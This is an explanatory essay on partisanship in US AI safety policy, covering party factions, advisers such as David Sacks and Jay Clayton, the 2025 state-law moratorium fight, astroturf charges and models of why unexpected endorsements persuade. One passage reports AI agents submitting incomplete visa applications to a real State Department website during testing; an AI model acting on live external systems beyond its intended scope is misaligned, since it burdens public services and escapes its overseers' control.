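# Partisanship in AI policy: how party-aligned figures gain influence and what this does to the durability of safety rules

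## What partisanship in AI policy means and how the parties took sides

AI safety policy is the set of rules and institutions governments use to try to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as tests before release, incident reports, outside audits and limits on what a company may release. A few years ago the two main American parties had no clearly opposed views on it. By 2026 Democratic politicians mostly wanted more regulation and Republican politicians mostly wanted less. Much of the argument now involves party-aligned figures, meaning officials, politicians, commentators or organisers whom the public or policymakers identify with one party or one of its factions. Their arrival can affect whom policymakers listen to and how durable policies are. Durability here means how long a policy stays in force, funded and enforced, especially after another party takes power.

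Most of the evidence comes from the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have their headquarters there, so American rules apply to the companies that build many of the most capable systems. Two parties alternate in power, and a new president can cancel a predecessor's orders on the first day, so the effect of a change of party is unusually easy to see. Political scientists have also done much of their work on party loyalty with American voters. Partisanship may well work differently in countries with several parties and coalition governments, and American evidence is not enough to establish how.

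### Three meanings of "partisan"

Partisanship can refer to the people involved, as when a well-known Republican or Democrat takes up a cause. It can also refer to the distance between the parties' positions. When that distance grows, political scientists call it polarisation, and they measure it separately for voters and politicians. Or it can refer to whether a rule was adopted with one party's votes, both parties' votes, or no vote in Congress. People confuse these meanings because the things they describe often occur together, though they can also occur separately.

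Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah legislature, holds a position on AI policy that people would probably guess wrong if they knew only his party. He wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, as Keith (2026) reported from a December 1 panel in Washington in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He also opposes a broad federal override of state AI laws, which a Republican president had by then spent a year pursuing.

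The parties in Congress tend to hold different views on AI, but they have voted together on some AI-related measures. In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, classified 256 senators and representatives, a little under half of the total, by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans in this group were generally positive toward AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent in either party took the other party's usual view. Yet in 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, on intimate images published without consent, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation.

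Mathur calls her own method subjective, and about a dozen Democrats left her "critical" group after their offices objected. A member's general attitude to AI is also a rough guide to their position on safety rules. Still, a wide gap between the parties can coexist with a lopsided vote, because members vote on a specific text rather than on AI in general. Neither of those two votes set a rule for the most advanced models, where agreement may be harder to find.

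The reverse happened with the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which belonged to one party even though the two parties stood fairly close on AI. President Joe Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, without a vote in Congress, since a president can issue orders alone. Democrats who were in Congress at the time later told NOTUS that the parties were still working together on AI. They may remember the period too favorably, but leaders of both parties did set up a joint task force within four months of the order.

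### How a federal rule comes about

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote, but it can draw only on powers that the Constitution or an existing law gives the president, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. A statute is an act of Congress. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must normally sign it. It then remains law until Congress repeals it, it expires, or a court strikes it down.

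An agency rule falls between the two. A department or commission uses authority from a statute to bind companies or people directly. It usually has to publish a draft and take comments before issuing the rule, and has to go through similar steps to withdraw it. On November 16, 2026, for instance, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese AI developers who rent computing power on restricted chips through data centres abroad, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

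Statutes last longer than orders partly because they are hard to pass. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate (the filibuster), and overcoming a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 senators. Some budget bills can avoid the 60-vote requirement through a procedure called reconciliation, which Republicans used in 2025 to try to pass their ban on state AI regulation. The president can also veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

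In the Congress that convenes in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, by Lau and colleagues' December 1 count. If they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto, with every member voting, would take eleven Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. A post-election analysis in the National Law Review concludes that AI bills will need either support from both parties or a place in legislation that Congress cannot easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill.

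Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It comes up often in AI policy because states such as California, New York and Colorado have passed AI laws while Congress has passed little. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from setting stricter rules, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. A ceiling gives companies one set of obligations, but it takes away state legislators' power to respond to new developments.

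Congress can preempt state laws by statute, and an agency can do so where Congress has given it that power. Whether any agency has that power for AI is disputed. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 in July 2026 to seek comment on a statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center responded that the commission has no such authority. The center is an advocacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. The question was still open at the end of November.

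### From a joint task force to divided government

The most deliberate attempt at a shared position began in February 2024, when Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced a task force on AI and appointed twelve members each. Two Californians led it, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. Its members, listed in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the Democratic left to Eric Burlison of the conservative Freedom Caucus. On December 17, 2024, the task force delivered a 253-page report with 85 recommendations. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, told NOTUS that all 24 members endorsed them. The recommendations were not binding, however, and Lieu described the report as only a first step.

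Donald Trump took office five weeks later, on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's AI order that day. It was one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which also covered climate and Covid-19 policy. Three days later, he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

House Republicans then proposed to stop most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Republican-majority Senate rejected the proposal on July 1, 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he directed government lawyers to challenge state AI laws, used federal grant conditions to discourage those laws, and asked his advisers to draft a federal statute to preempt them.

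His next major order on AI moved partly in the other direction. Trump had planned to sign a version on May 21, 2026, but held off over worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On June 2 he signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which developers can choose to give the government early access to certain frontier models, as the most advanced models are called.

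On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on worries about AI, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Trump, a Republican, stays in office until January 2029, so he will be able to veto bills that the Democratic Congress passes from January 2027.

The split between the parties is harder to date. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress". A Democrat has an obvious reason to blame Trump, but Republicans in the same article also describe a divide. Troy Downing of Montana said that Democrats want heavier-handed regulation and that he wants a more permissive approach.

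But the sorting seems to have been uneven. Dan Schnur still saw no settled answer in either party in his AllSides opinion piece *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* (December 2025). He pointed to the Democratic governors of California and New York, who had signed some AI oversight laws but derailed stronger ones under pressure from technology donors. Six months later, Mathur found Congress largely sorted by party. Their findings may differ partly because Schnur looked mostly at governors and possible presidential candidates, while Mathur counted members of Congress.

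### The factions

Members of the same party disagree a good deal about AI policy, especially Republicans. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who side with the Republican Party and favour fast AI development and light regulation. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that they bring expertise, business ties and economic credibility to Trump but, unlike the Christian right, no bloc of voters. In *The Devil You Know*, he treats this as their main weakness.

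MAGA populists are supporters of Trump's movement who distrust large technology companies and want limits on AI. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the best known of them in Congress, and their proposals include restricting children's use of chatbots and the building of data centres, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. Who speaks for them is disputed. A group called Humans First claims to represent the MAGA base, but a source in Axios's *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) said that nobody in the group has any access to the White House or influence there.

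Leicht argues in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* that this quarrel arises because the right's starting commitments conflict over AI. Support for small government conflicts with suspicion of technology companies, and protecting jobs is hard to reconcile with racing for strategic supremacy. Leicht thought the left had not yet faced such a conflict. That contrast looked too simple by November 2026, when the National Law Review listed Democratic disagreements over licences, federal charters, liability and taxes for AI companies.

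Safety advocates think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want binding rules for the leading developers. Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute, who maps these groups in Gage (2026), *The AI factions*, adds that they want both parties to treat the issue as their own. They have ties to the industry, since Anthropic, a developer that such rules would cover, has put $40 million into their main political network.

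Left populists worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself, and they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. Teachers' unions, technology workers and Democratic donors fund them. Left populists and MAGA populists both oppose the tech right on local data centres. Axios reported that Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is looking for similar common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance.

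Finally, some legislators look for bills that both parties can vote for. In June 2026 Obernolte, who had chaired the task force, joined the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft that would set national rules for AI developers and preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November Beyer, another Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. That month, with a Democratic majority on the way, Trahan was rewriting the bill she and Obernolte had drafted so that it would override only the weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without him.

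## How party-aligned figures gained a place in AI policy

Obernolte and Trahan can draft a national AI bill because they sit in Congress, but some of the people with the most influence over AI policy have never won an election. Presidents hired some of them as advisers, and others built audiences that politicians were afraid to lose. Occasionally, an ordinary member of Congress has had great influence for a few days because a bill's passage depended on that member's vote.

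### Appointment

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI in the later part of Biden's term, came from Georgetown University, where he studied cybersecurity and AI. He brought technical knowledge, while colleagues such as Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff and a veteran of the Clinton White House, brought party experience. They and other officials produced the October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Their access and the order both ended with Biden's term.

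David Sacks, who became Trump's main adviser on AI, had almost the opposite background. He made his money in Silicon Valley, as an early executive of PayPal and the founder of Yammer, a workplace messaging company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion. He then co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and became a host of All-In, a popular podcast on business and politics. His loyalty to Trump was fairly recent. He gave nearly $70,000 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, and in 2023 he helped two of Trump's rivals, Ron DeSantis and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

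In June 2024 Sacks hosted a fundraiser at his San Francisco home that raised about $12 million for Trump. Fortune (2024) described him as one of Trump's most prominent supporters in Silicon Valley and a close associate of JD Vance, the incoming vice-president. On December 5, 2024, Trump named him "AI and crypto czar", an adviser who coordinates policy across departments. The title carries no legal power, so Sacks could not issue a rule or block a product, but he could influence what the president signed.

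He took the job as a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who may work no more than 130 days in any 365. He did not need Senate confirmation and could keep many of his business interests. In a letter, Senator Warren's office (2025) set out the Democratic objection that such employees have looser ethics rules, and may even take private pay for time they spend on government work, because the law expects them to be temporary.

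The people around Sacks came from different backgrounds. Michael Kratsios had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then worked for Scale AI, which supplies training data, and in 2025 won Senate confirmation as head of the White House science office. Dean Ball, a policy researcher with a widely read newsletter, joined that office in April 2025 and left in August. Sriram Krishnan came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the far-right commentator Laura Loomer was attacking the plan to hire Krishnan even before Trump took office. Skilled immigration was already dividing Trump's technology allies from his older supporters.

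Ball drafted much of the group's best-known product, the AI Action Plan, a 28-page set of recommendations and instructions to federal agencies. Most of it was about building data centres faster, removing regulation and selling American AI abroad, though it also had agencies evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The administration unveiled it on July 23, 2025, at an event that Sacks's podcast co-hosted with a coalition of legislators and technology investors, according to Fortune (2025). Sacks went through the plan on stage with his podcast co-hosts.

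Sacks and Krishnan also pushed for federal preemption of state AI laws. Congress rejected the proposal in July 2025, and Trump's order that December pursued part of the same aim without a vote. By then some conservatives were blaming Sacks personally. In an interview for Weigel (2025), *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, called him a representative of Big Tech whose interests did not match those of Trump's voters.

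Sacks left the post in March 2026. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist and a leading MAGA populist, declared him "resoundingly defeated", according to Raw Story's *Steve Bannon scorches departing Trump czar*. Mitchell (2026), however, says in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks left because he had used up his 130 days, as he had indicated in a television interview.

Later events do not fit Bannon's version very well. Sacks became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. In September, Basu called the alliance between MAGA and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable" in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026). In October, Sacks was still advising Trump on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026).

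His departure did change who ran policy from day to day. Krishnan was also preparing to leave, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes influence passing to a wider group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked on preemption with Sacks and Krishnan, continued their approach inside the White House.

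A presidential adviser can set the general direction of AI policy and still have a department head decide a particular case. Lutnick had legal authority over exports, which Sacks never had. On June 12, 2026, Lutnick's department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Axios described the result as, in effect, a licensing regime, although the administration's AI advisers had spent more than a year arguing for lighter regulation. Sacks publicly defended the government's position the next day.

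Trump chose Jay Clayton as the next czar on October 4, 2026. Clayton was a Wall Street lawyer who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. He later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan and became director of national intelligence in the summer of 2026. He had no background in the technology industry, but he had a record of enforcement, including cases against cryptocurrency companies, and Trump had already trusted him with three senior jobs.

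Jay Clayton leads a new Super Intelligence Force, so named because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The force reports to Trump and Wiles, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton therefore has regular access to officials who can open investigations.

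So far he has resisted a slowdown but shown some interest in binding duties. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that in September he rejected calls for a pause in AI development, citing work in other countries. On October 17 he said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". This followed news that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting, which safety advocates have also wanted.

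The task force's instructions are narrower than those remarks. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI risks and suggest how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own unit to work with Clayton's task force. Under the department's memorandum, the unit is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement but also promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Clayton's effect on policy still depends mostly on what he recommends in February and whether Trump accepts it.

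Companies also hire people for their party connections. Dina Powell McCormick, Trump's deputy national security adviser in his first term, spent 2026 building Meta's relations with his administration. After the Democrats won Congress in November, some people inside Meta questioned whether she had leaned too far towards the Republicans, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. In late October, senior Democrats had written to the company to ask about its spending on Trump's projects and its temporary shutdown of an anti-Trump Instagram account. Meta had also given money to Democratic groups and hired Democratic operatives, but its relationship with the administration was more visible and drew the questions.

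### An audience

Sacks kept an audience after he left the White House and continued to comment on AI policy. In September 2026 he told technology leaders who wanted to slow down to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". KUNR took this as support for a slowdown, but it fits at least as well with his older view that companies may restrain themselves but the government should not force them to.

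He was blunter on All-In after the midterms. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on a partisan website, quotes him predicting that Democrats would require developers to get federal approval for frontier models and use that power to build "a surveillance and censorship state".

The same article also reports that, before the election, Republican Senate leader John Thune and his fellow Republican Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill to let the government block unsafe models, with a right of appeal to the courts. Trump's Commerce Department had already forced two models offline. Government control over releases therefore had support in both parties when Sacks described it to his listeners as a Democratic plan for censorship.

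Bannon reaches a different part of the right. He helped run Trump's 2016 campaign, worked briefly in the White House, and now hosts *War Room*, a political show with a loyal following among MAGA populists. Joe Allen is the show's main commentator on AI. He wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits), and Bannon wrote the foreword. Allen told Woolf he considered trying to build something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors".

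Religious objections like this one can lead to the same policies as a technical worry about losing control of AI. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who now runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the central issue on the right was "man's place in the cosmos". A conservative messenger may also persuade conservatives in a way a safety researcher cannot.

In September 2025, speakers at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington presented these arguments to about 1,200 people, including Trump administration staff. Josh Hawley spoke about unemployment, and others discussed censorship and transhumanism. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, said that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Because many listeners find extinction remote, he spent most of his talk arguing that even if humanity survived,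 such AI would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He wanted all countries to stop developing it at once.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, also spoke, and compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller told him during the question period that the AI industry shared almost nothing with national conservatism. Toscano suggested that conservatives work with labour unions, which would once have been odd at a conference like this. Bannon closed the event by saying that he did not want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people, and the crowd applauded.

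It is hard to trace any policy to the conference. Three months later, despite the populists' resistance, Trump signed the order against state AI laws. The applause is also weak evidence of support for safety rules. Many of the complaints were about lost jobs, sexual chatbots, or technology companies suppressing conservative opinions. A conservative who mainly dislikes the politics of today's chatbots might be satisfied with one that shared his views, and a government could address several of these complaints without testing any frontier model for dangerous abilities.

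Allen has since helped to organise this audience by co-founding Humans First, which holds town halls and supports state bills on AI. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in The Dossier that is hostile to the group, reports that he also attended a conference in New Orleans in January 2026, where about 90 political and civic leaders worked on a Pro-Human AI Declaration. The signatories ranged from Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. But their signatures do not show that the group has access to policymakers, and the anonymous source who told Axios that nobody in Humans First had influence in the White House may well be right.

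On the left, Bernie Sanders has both a public following and a vote in the Senate. An independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, he ran twice for their presidential nomination and still draws large crowds. On AI, he has focused on who owns the technology and who loses work because of it. In December 2025 he called for a halt to new data centres, and in June 2026 he was proposing that the government hold shares in AI companies. Sacks called this a "stupidity tax", according to Fortune. Congress has adopted neither idea.

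Sanders's influence is easier to see in candidates than in laws. Abdul El-Sayed, whom he endorsed, won a Senate seat in Michigan in November 2026. El-Sayed's campaign plan, which Freedom Bunker quotes, called for a cabinet-level agency with the power to "inspect labs, block releases, and order a pause". He can introduce a bill to create the agency from January, but to pass it he will need the votes of many other senators who did not campaign on the idea.

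### A pivotal vote

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added the ten-year ban on state AI regulation, known as the moratorium, to Trump's budget bill. The filibuster did not apply to that bill. The House passed it on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. According to Woolf, serious opposition to the moratorium began only after that vote.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and at the time one of Trump's best-known supporters, then said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill. She called it a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted against the bill if she had known. If all other votes had stayed the same, her switch would have defeated it, though party leaders might have found another vote, since two Republicans had missed the roll call. Her objection still mattered because any change by the Senate would send the bill back to the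 House, where she could vote against it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas led the defence of the moratorium. Hawley was among the first to attack it, and two other Republicans, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, also rebelled. An amendment to delete the moratorium needed a simple majority, and a tie would have left it in place. Democrats and their independent allies held 47 of the 100 seats, so if they all voted for deletion, they still needed four Republicans, one more than the three who had rebelled.

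Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee could be the fourth. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she had worked for years on children's safety online. Cruz negotiated a compromise with her that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some kinds of state law. Bannon and others then complained angrily to her office. Blackburn dropped the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

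The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to delete the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against, so even Cruz voted to delete the provision he had been defending. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that by then everyone had realised "the votes weren't there". Once a provision is sure to lose, its supporters gain little by going on record for it. The tally is therefore a poor guide to how many senators had objected to the moratorium a day earlier.

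The populists supplied only a small part of those votes, and most of the votes needed came from Democrats, who had their own reasons for opposing a measure that favored the technology industry. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked Congress to drop the moratorium. In their letter, they praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" and objected to losing state power. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted light regulation but did not want to lose a new state law protecting children. Concerns like hers would have existed without Bannon or Greene.

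Populist pressure probably helped to bring over the last Republican or two, but it would not have been enough if the Senate had been less lopsided to begin with. Hawley made it respectable for a Trump supporter to oppose the provision early, and pressure from Bannon's side came just before Blackburn abandoned her deal. The timing suggests that the pressure influenced her, but she had other reasons too, and said publicly that the wording did not do enough for children, creative workers and conservatives. Woolf's account also relies heavily on people from groups that campaigned against the moratorium, who have an interest in describing a broad revolt.

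The victory also applied to only one bill. By November 2025 the proposal was back, as Weigel reported, and Greene again insisted that states keep the right to regulate AI. Trump's order the next month bypassed Congress. A legislator whose support is essential to a budget bill has no comparable leverage over an executive order. Blackburn lost her bargaining position as soon as the Senate had voted, and Greene left the House in January 2026.

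### The charge of manufactured support

Conservative opposition had helped defeat the moratorium, which gave supporters of faster AI development a reason to question where that opposition came from. Some of them say that donors to AI safety groups paid for it. They usually mean donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good, and whose funders have spent heavily on reducing AI risks.

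The Dossier, a conservative publication, calls Humans First "astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots movement. It says that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal founded the group and that both worked at the Center for AI Safety. According to the article, the center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Dossier also reports that the Humans First website does not name the founders. The article includes no response from Humans First.

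Company filings and grant records could confirm or refute much of that. Even if every detail is right, it would show only that people close to safety donors organised a conservative group and were not open about it, not that the donors created conservatives' opinions. Even *The Dossier* accepts that Bannon's and Beck's scepticism may be genuine, and says that the organisers "harvested" existing views.

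The dates support that concession. Hawley, Greene and the governors had all taken their positions by the start of July 2025, six months before the New Orleans conference. But safety advocates were already talking to conservatives by then, and groups such as Beall's were lobbying against the moratorium. Miller, who gave one of the fiercest speeches at the National Conservatism Conference, is openly conservative and also takes part in the safety movement's discussions, so it makes little sense to assign him to only one of the two groups.

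The industry has made a similar charge against a Democrat. Josh Vlasto speaks for Leading the Future, a super PAC the AI industry funds to support candidates who share its views. He told Weigel that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI safety bill, was acting for the effective altruism movement. Bores replied that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman". Vlasto used to advise Chuck Schumer, a leading Senate Democrat, so party-aligned people work for the industry's organisations too.

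Money from an interested donor is weak evidence that a political position is fake. Better evidence is whether the person held the view before receiving the money and keeps it when it becomes inconvenient. Allen published his book in 2023, and Bannon still attacks the AI policy of a president he otherwise supports. Humans First is harder to defend on disclosure, because if its founders did come from a safety organisation, the people at its town halls had good reason to want to know.

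## Why an unexpected endorsement carries weight

The quarrel over Humans First is partly about how strong its support is as evidence. Policymakers learn little when a safety researcher asks for limits on AI, because they expected it. They may learn more from an endorsement against type, which is support for a policy from someone who would be expected to oppose it, given their known leanings. Such a person probably had a reason strong enough to overcome those leanings. If the reason was a donor's money, the endorsement is much weaker evidence that the policy is good.

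### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain AI risk is serious. A commentator who usually opposes regulation then endorses a rule to reduce that risk. How far she should change her mind depends on how likely he was to endorse the rule if the risk is serious, and how likely if it is not. Suppose those probabilities are 40 per cent and 2 per cent.

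Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, is easiest to follow with counts. Imagine 1,000 such risks, of which 300 are serious. The commentator would endorse a rule for 120 of the serious ones and for 14 of the other 700. That makes 134 endorsements, and about 90 per cent of them concern a serious risk. As a formula:

P(serious, given the endorsement) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02) = 0.12 / 0.134 ≈ 0.90

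A known supporter of regulation might endorse rules for 95 per cent of the serious risks and 60 per cent of the others. That would be 285 endorsements for serious risks and 420 for the others, so hearing one raises the legislator's belief that the risk is serious only from 30 to about 40 per cent. The opponent's endorsement is stronger evidence because the opponent is 20 times as likely to endorse a rule when the risk is serious as when it is not, while the supporter is less than twice as likely. This is true even though the supporter catches more of the serious risks, most of which the opponent misses.

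| Speaker | Endorses if risk is serious | Endorses if it is not | Belief after endorsement | Belief after no endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known opponent of regulation | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
| Known supporter of regulation | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Opponent under suspicion of recruitment | 40% | 20% | 46% | 24% |

The supporter's silence is more informative than his endorsement. If even he sees no need for a rule, the legislator can nearly stop worrying.

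In the bottom row, listeners suspect that someone recruited the opponent, so they raise their estimate of how often he would endorse a rule against a minor risk from 2 to 20 per cent. His endorsement then leaves them about 46 per cent confident that the risk is serious. That figure doesn't account for the fact that a recruited commentator would also be more likely to endorse the rule if the risk were serious. Allowing for that, an 18 per cent suspicion that a donor bought his support lowers their confidence from 90 to about 52 per cent. An accusation of recruitment can therefore greatly weaken an endorsement, even among people who think the accusation is probably false.

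Listeners also need to know what to expect from a speaker, and his party is only a rough guide. They could expect Sacks, as one of the president's advisers, to defend the government's action against Anthropic's models whether or not the models were dangerous, even though his defence looks like an unexpected endorsement. Bannon's support for limits on AI is also less surprising than his party would suggest, because he distrusts the companies for other reasons.

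### Why consult a biased adviser

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert asked how a rational person should use advice that takes effort to get and is sometimes wrong. His decision maker chooses whatever gives her the best expected result. Biased advice is no easier for her to obtain, and she takes no pleasure in hearing her own opinion repeated. Calvert showed that under certain reasonable conditions she should still choose advisers who share her leanings. Psychologists call this selective exposure, and people often regard it as poor reasoning.

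The legislator in the example shows how this can be rational. Suppose she will vote for the rule only if she thinks the risk is more likely serious than not. At her current estimate of 30 per cent, she would vote against it. Consulting the supporter of regulation would move her estimate to either 40 or 5 per cent, so it cannot change her vote. If she consults the opponent, who shares her reluctance, there is about a 13 per cent chance that he endorses the rule and she votes for it.

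In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy, where leaders take the blame for serious mistakes. When an adviser who normally favours a course of action warns against it, the leader learns something a neutral adviser could not have told her.

Calvert took his adviser's bias as given. In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) let advisers choose what to say in their own interest. An adviser who dislikes a project recommends it only when its benefits are large, so his recommendation is rare but gives strong evidence for the project. But if he objects to nearly everything, a leader who already favours the project will ignore his objections. If she wants information, she does best with an adviser who shares her leanings.

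A leader's choice of adviser can change if she also needs parliament's approval. Letterie and Swank found that when the median member, who has half the others on either side, is opposed enough to the project, the leader should pick an adviser closer to that member's view. The adviser who best informs her decision may therefore not be the one who best helps her persuade parliament. Similarly, a conservative's endorsement may not change the vote of a Democrat who already wants AI safety rules, but it could still help her persuade a doubtful Republican.

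Expertise complicates the choice further. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, studied a leader who can consult an ally, a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. Sometimes she should consult only the expert, who will then be more truthful. If the expert's bias is stronger still, she should consult only the ally. Governments face a similar problem with AI developers, who know their own models best and have a great deal to gain from the rules.

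### When an unlikely politician can act

An unexpected supporter who holds office can adopt a policy as well as recommend it. Richard Nixon built his career on opposing communism and then, as president, opened relations with communist China in the early 1970s. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, tried to explain why such politicians sometimes succeed where a more natural supporter of the policy would fail.

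In their working paper, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) begin with an election. Each voter's preferred policy depends partly on taste and partly on conditions that affect everyone, such as how well markets work. The governing party knows these conditions better than voters do. It proposes a policy before the election and must carry it out if it wins. Voters see the proposal but cannot tell whether it reflects the conditions or a change inside the party.

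If a left-wing government proposes a right-wing policy, it moves towards the centre, which wins votes. But voters also take the proposal as a sign that conditions favour right-wing policies, which makes the right-wing opposition more attractive. The government gains overall if parties' internal politics vary more than conditions do, because voters then treat its proposal as weaker evidence about conditions.

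Under that assumption, moderate right-wing policies still come mostly from right-wing governments, but the most extreme ones are more likely to come from the left. The reverse is true of left-wing policies. These reversals are more likely when the parties are close together, when politicians care a lot about holding office, and when they know fairly well where the median voter stands.

Cukierman and Tommasi get a similar result from a simpler model, in which voters approve or reject a single proposal. A left-wing leader knows whether a left-wing policy, a right-wing policy or no change is best. Each policy is best with probability *p*, and no change is best with probability 1 − 2*p*. The leader leans far enough left to propose the left-wing policy even when no change is best, but she still proposes the right-wing policy when it is best.

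Voters know this about her. If she proposes the right-wing policy, they can be certain that conditions justify it, so they approve. If she proposes the left-wing policy, they put the chance that it is justified at only *p* / (1 − *p*). When *p* is 20 per cent, that chance is 25 per cent, and they vote against the policy. They reject her left-wing proposals whenever *p* is below one third, even those the country needs. Cukierman and Tommasi compare this to crying wolf. Safety advocates may have the same problem, because a correct warning persuades few people if everyone thinks the advocates would have given it anyway.

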